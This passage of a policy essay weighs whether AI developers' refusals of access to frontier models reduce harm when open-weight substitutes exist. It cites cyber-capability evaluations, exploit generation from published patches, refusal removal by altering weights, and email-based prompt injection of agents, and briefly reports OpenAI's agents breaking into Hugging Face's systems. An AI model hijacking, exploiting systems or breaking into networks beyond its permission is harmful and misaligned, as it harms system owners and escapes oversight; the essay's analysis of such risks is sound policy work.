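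The calculation is probably too optimistic, because attackers can learn from the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the program's code but had not yet sent them to users. Comparing the old code with the new shows an attacker where the flaw was, so a model can write an exploit even if it couldn't have found the flaw on its own. A head start can therefore end before open models catch up with the refused one.

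The measured lag can also understate how long a refusal remains effective. It compares an open model with past closed models, but a refusal works until open models match the model being refused, which takes longer if that model was a large jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes tests of K3 in July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 did finish the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts. At that point, withholding Mythos Preview was still delaying exploits, though it did less to delay attacks on weak networks.

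When no repair is possible, a delay prevents only the harm that would have happened during it. Four months without a model that helps make biological weapons does much more good if governments use the time to improve detection or stockpile vaccines. A developer can also refuse access to each new model, as Anthropic does with customers in China. For as long as the ban continues, anyone who obeys it and relies on open models stays behind by about the time those models take to catch up.

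### Who can run a substitute

According to CafeF, K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. Few individuals own such a server, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent one. People with only a good home computer have to wait longer for a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for such machines matched frontier models within a year. A refusal might therefore delay a state agency by four months and a teenager with a gaming computer by closer to a year.

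Anyone can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run the model for them. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the hosting company can see the requests and close the account, so a user may have trouble getting both a low price and complete privacy.

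Some people also lack the skill to switch to an open-weight model. Someone has to set up the server, connect the model to the right tools and recognise when its answers are wrong. Skill matters less each year as models do more of the work, and one skilled person can package a modified model for many others to use.

### Whether refused users moved

The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, but the company had just released GLM-5.2, which would have interested investors anyway. Four days after the order, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group predicted that companies and governments would explore alternatives, including Chinese open models. Some may have stopped when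 Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Gordon also reported that, in the week of the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, were all Chinese. Most of that week had passed before Anthropic switched the models off, so the suspension cannot have caused a lead that already existed. Price is a better explanation, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

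OhmyNews reported in *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* that by the third week of November, seven of OpenRouter's top ten models were Chinese and accounted for 89% of the tokens in that ranking. Weekly use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had quadrupled in two months. That growth came long after the suspension ended, which again suggests that price or quality drove it. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy, while many large companies buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. Token counts also give more weight to cheap models, which people can afford to use heavily.

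Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Hugging Face figures cited by Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, published by the state-run Global Times, reports that Zhipu's GLM series accounted for more than 60% of the use of open-weight models on Databricks, a data platform. Both figures show which open models people prefer. A customer who switched to GLM from Meta's Llama would raise them as much as one who switched after losing access to Claude.

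Open models were also improving. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming work that had made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work. A business might therefore have switched that summer even if Anthropic had never refused anyone.

The effect of the earlier bans in China is just as hard to isolate. When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from China, Reuters reported that Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu offered OpenAI's customers free use of their own models and help with switching. No published count seems to show how many switched. China also blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register AI services for the public, so most ordinary users there would have ended up with domestic models even without OpenAI's decision.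 After Anthropic's 2025 ban, many Chinese programmers kept using Claude through resellers.

The clearest report of displacement concerns distillation. etnet's *智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026) relays a Reuters article in which an unnamed source said that Moonshot had begun copying from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to get. Moonshot reportedly moved to other American models, not to an open-weight one, so stricter controls at two companies led to more copying from two others. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

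Better evidence would require following the same customers over time. Anthropic could report how many of Fable 5's business customers reduced their use of Claude after the suspension and whether they returned in July. Comparing them with customers who had never used Fable 5 would help separate the effect of the suspension from that of falling prices, because both groups could buy the same cheap Chinese models.

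### When displacement raises the risk

No host monitors a downloaded model, so its main safeguard is its training to refuse dangerous requests. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 openly malicious cyber requests, the model refused most of them. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build exploits but stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. CAISI used only prompts, while someone with their own copy can also alter the weights to remove the refusals.

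Refusing access can also make harmless users less secure if they switch to open-weight models. An attacker can hide instructions in an email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to hijack this way than other open-weight models, but easier than the closed American models it tested. A company that loses access to Claude and moves its office assistant to GLM-5.2 may therefore become a slightly easier target.

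Despite these risks, refusal can reduce harm if the substitute is weak enough. Suppose a host would catch and stop 40% of the harm that attackers could do with its model. If it refuses them and they switch to an unmonitored model, the refusal reduces harm only if they can do less than 60% as much harm with that model as with the refused one. When a strong open-weight model is available, a host that detects misuse well should therefore sometimes prefer to keep a suspicious customer and monitor him, while a host that rarely detects misuse has little reason to do so.

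The simulated attack gives a rough idea of how weak a substitute can be. K3 finished it in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in 6 and 7. An attacker who tried ten times with K3, with the same 10% chance each time, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulated network was undefended, so repeated attempts cost only money. On a real network, each failure might alert the defenders, which would make the stronger models' higher success rate more valuable.

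Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which he says a hospital can't do.

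The same article says that the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones. If so, the review leaves out open-source models even though, unlike the models it covers, they cannot be withdrawn once released.

### Whether crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because locks or cameras in one place might only send thieves somewhere else. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They found displacement in 26% of the observations they examined. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times the measure did not cover. In the studies where they could compare totals, the measures usually prevented more crime than they displaced nearby.

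Not every refused user will find another model. Many burglars give up when a house is hard to enter, and some people who would misuse Claude on impulse probably won't set up a server to run an open-weight model.

Steering locks are a closer comparison. From 1971, Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. West Germany had required them on all cars in the 1960s, and car theft fell substantially. A developer that restricts only its own model is in Britain's position, because unrestricted alternatives are still available. Even so, Britain's new cars were harder to steal, and Anthropic can similarly restrict access to abilities that only its model has.

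The comparison fails in several ways. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel and learn an unfamiliar area, while changing AI models may only require editing a line of code. A thief who finds an unlocked car gets one car, but a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can give the result to thousands of others. The locks became more effective as the older cars gradually disappeared from British roads, whereas each refusal becomes less effective as open-weight models improve. Most of the studies concern opportunistic crimes, so they are weak evidence about a paid state hacking group with a particular target.

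### Encryption exports in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally allowed companies to export only weak versions. Encryption's strength depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Export versions usually had 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare time on about a hundred computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days.

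When the United States restricted exports of encryption, foreigners could get it from other sources. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP, released in the United States in 1991, soon spread abroad. By 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the export controls in January 2000.

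The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, which gave intelligence agencies more time to read foreign messages, according to a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. The report also found that the controls harmed users at home, because some companies preferred to sell one weak product everywhere instead of maintaining two. Americans were harmed in a similar way in June 2026, when Anthropic switched its models off for everyone.

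Encryption software was much easier to replace than a frontier model is. Researchers had published strong methods, and a few good programmers could turn them into a product that ran on an ordinary computer and protected messages as well as the American one. Once that product existed, refusing to export the American one did not keep strong encryption from anyone who used the substitute. A model like Mythos 5 takes enormous computing power to train, so foreign substitutes arrive later and are often worse. A company that hosts a model also keeps control of it, whereas an exporter of encryption software gave up control of every copy it sold.

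The analogy to encryption fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. The US government could forbid American companies to publish weights, but a foreign laboratory could still publish its own, as foreign programmers did with encryption software.

### Whether refusals speed up rivals

Critics say refusals create a protected market for rival developers and give foreign governments a reason to build their own models. Gordon quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who said the June order would increase the use of Chinese open models and push ambitious countries, such as those in the Middle East, to develop their own. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean company Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. But Asian governments were already funding such projects, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

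Much of the evidence for this view comes from controls on chips. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company was training its next Qwen model on its own processors, according to Global Times. CafeF reports that Huawei's chips could run K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot published it. US restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave both Alibaba and Huawei a strong reason to develop their own. A refusal to sell access to Claude creates a different incentive for a rival laboratory, which already wants to sell a competing model and gains customers from the refusal.

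Supporters of refusal reply that rivals lose answers they would otherwise copy. The best support for this argument is the Reuters report behind etnet's summary, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed, which one unnamed source attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

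This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and a laboratory that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame someone else. The safeguards that reportedly caused the delay are also separate from the regional ban, which Chinese laboratories had evaded for months. During the delay, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which keeps an older, smaller model as its base and, Zhipu claims, matches models several times its size. If so, the safeguards also pushed the company towards more efficient methods.

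Refusing to answer may limit particular abilities more than overall progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. A laboratory cannot copy an answer that the original model refuses to give, so a model trained partly on Claude's output could learn Claude's programming skills without its most dangerous ones. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how Moonshot trained K3.

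Both sides could be right about different periods. A laboratory that loses access to Claude's answers has to find other training data immediately, whereas it takes years to train researchers and build chip factories. A refusal might therefore lengthen the lag in 2027 but help shorten it in 2032.

Chip controls will make the effect of refusals even harder to see. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot rents computing power overseas, and one of Reuters' sources said it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses that supply entirely. If Moonshot were the only source of open models and released them at regular intervals, a 12-month gap would raise the average age of its latest model from three months to six. Users who depended on it would fall about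 three months further behind, even if Anthropic and OpenAI did not change what they refused them.

The lag also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that Alibaba promised in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its top line. Three months later, Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only by monthly subscription and announced no plan to release its weights. Users refused access elsewhere can still pay for such a model, but Alibaba can monitor them, change the terms or cut them off.
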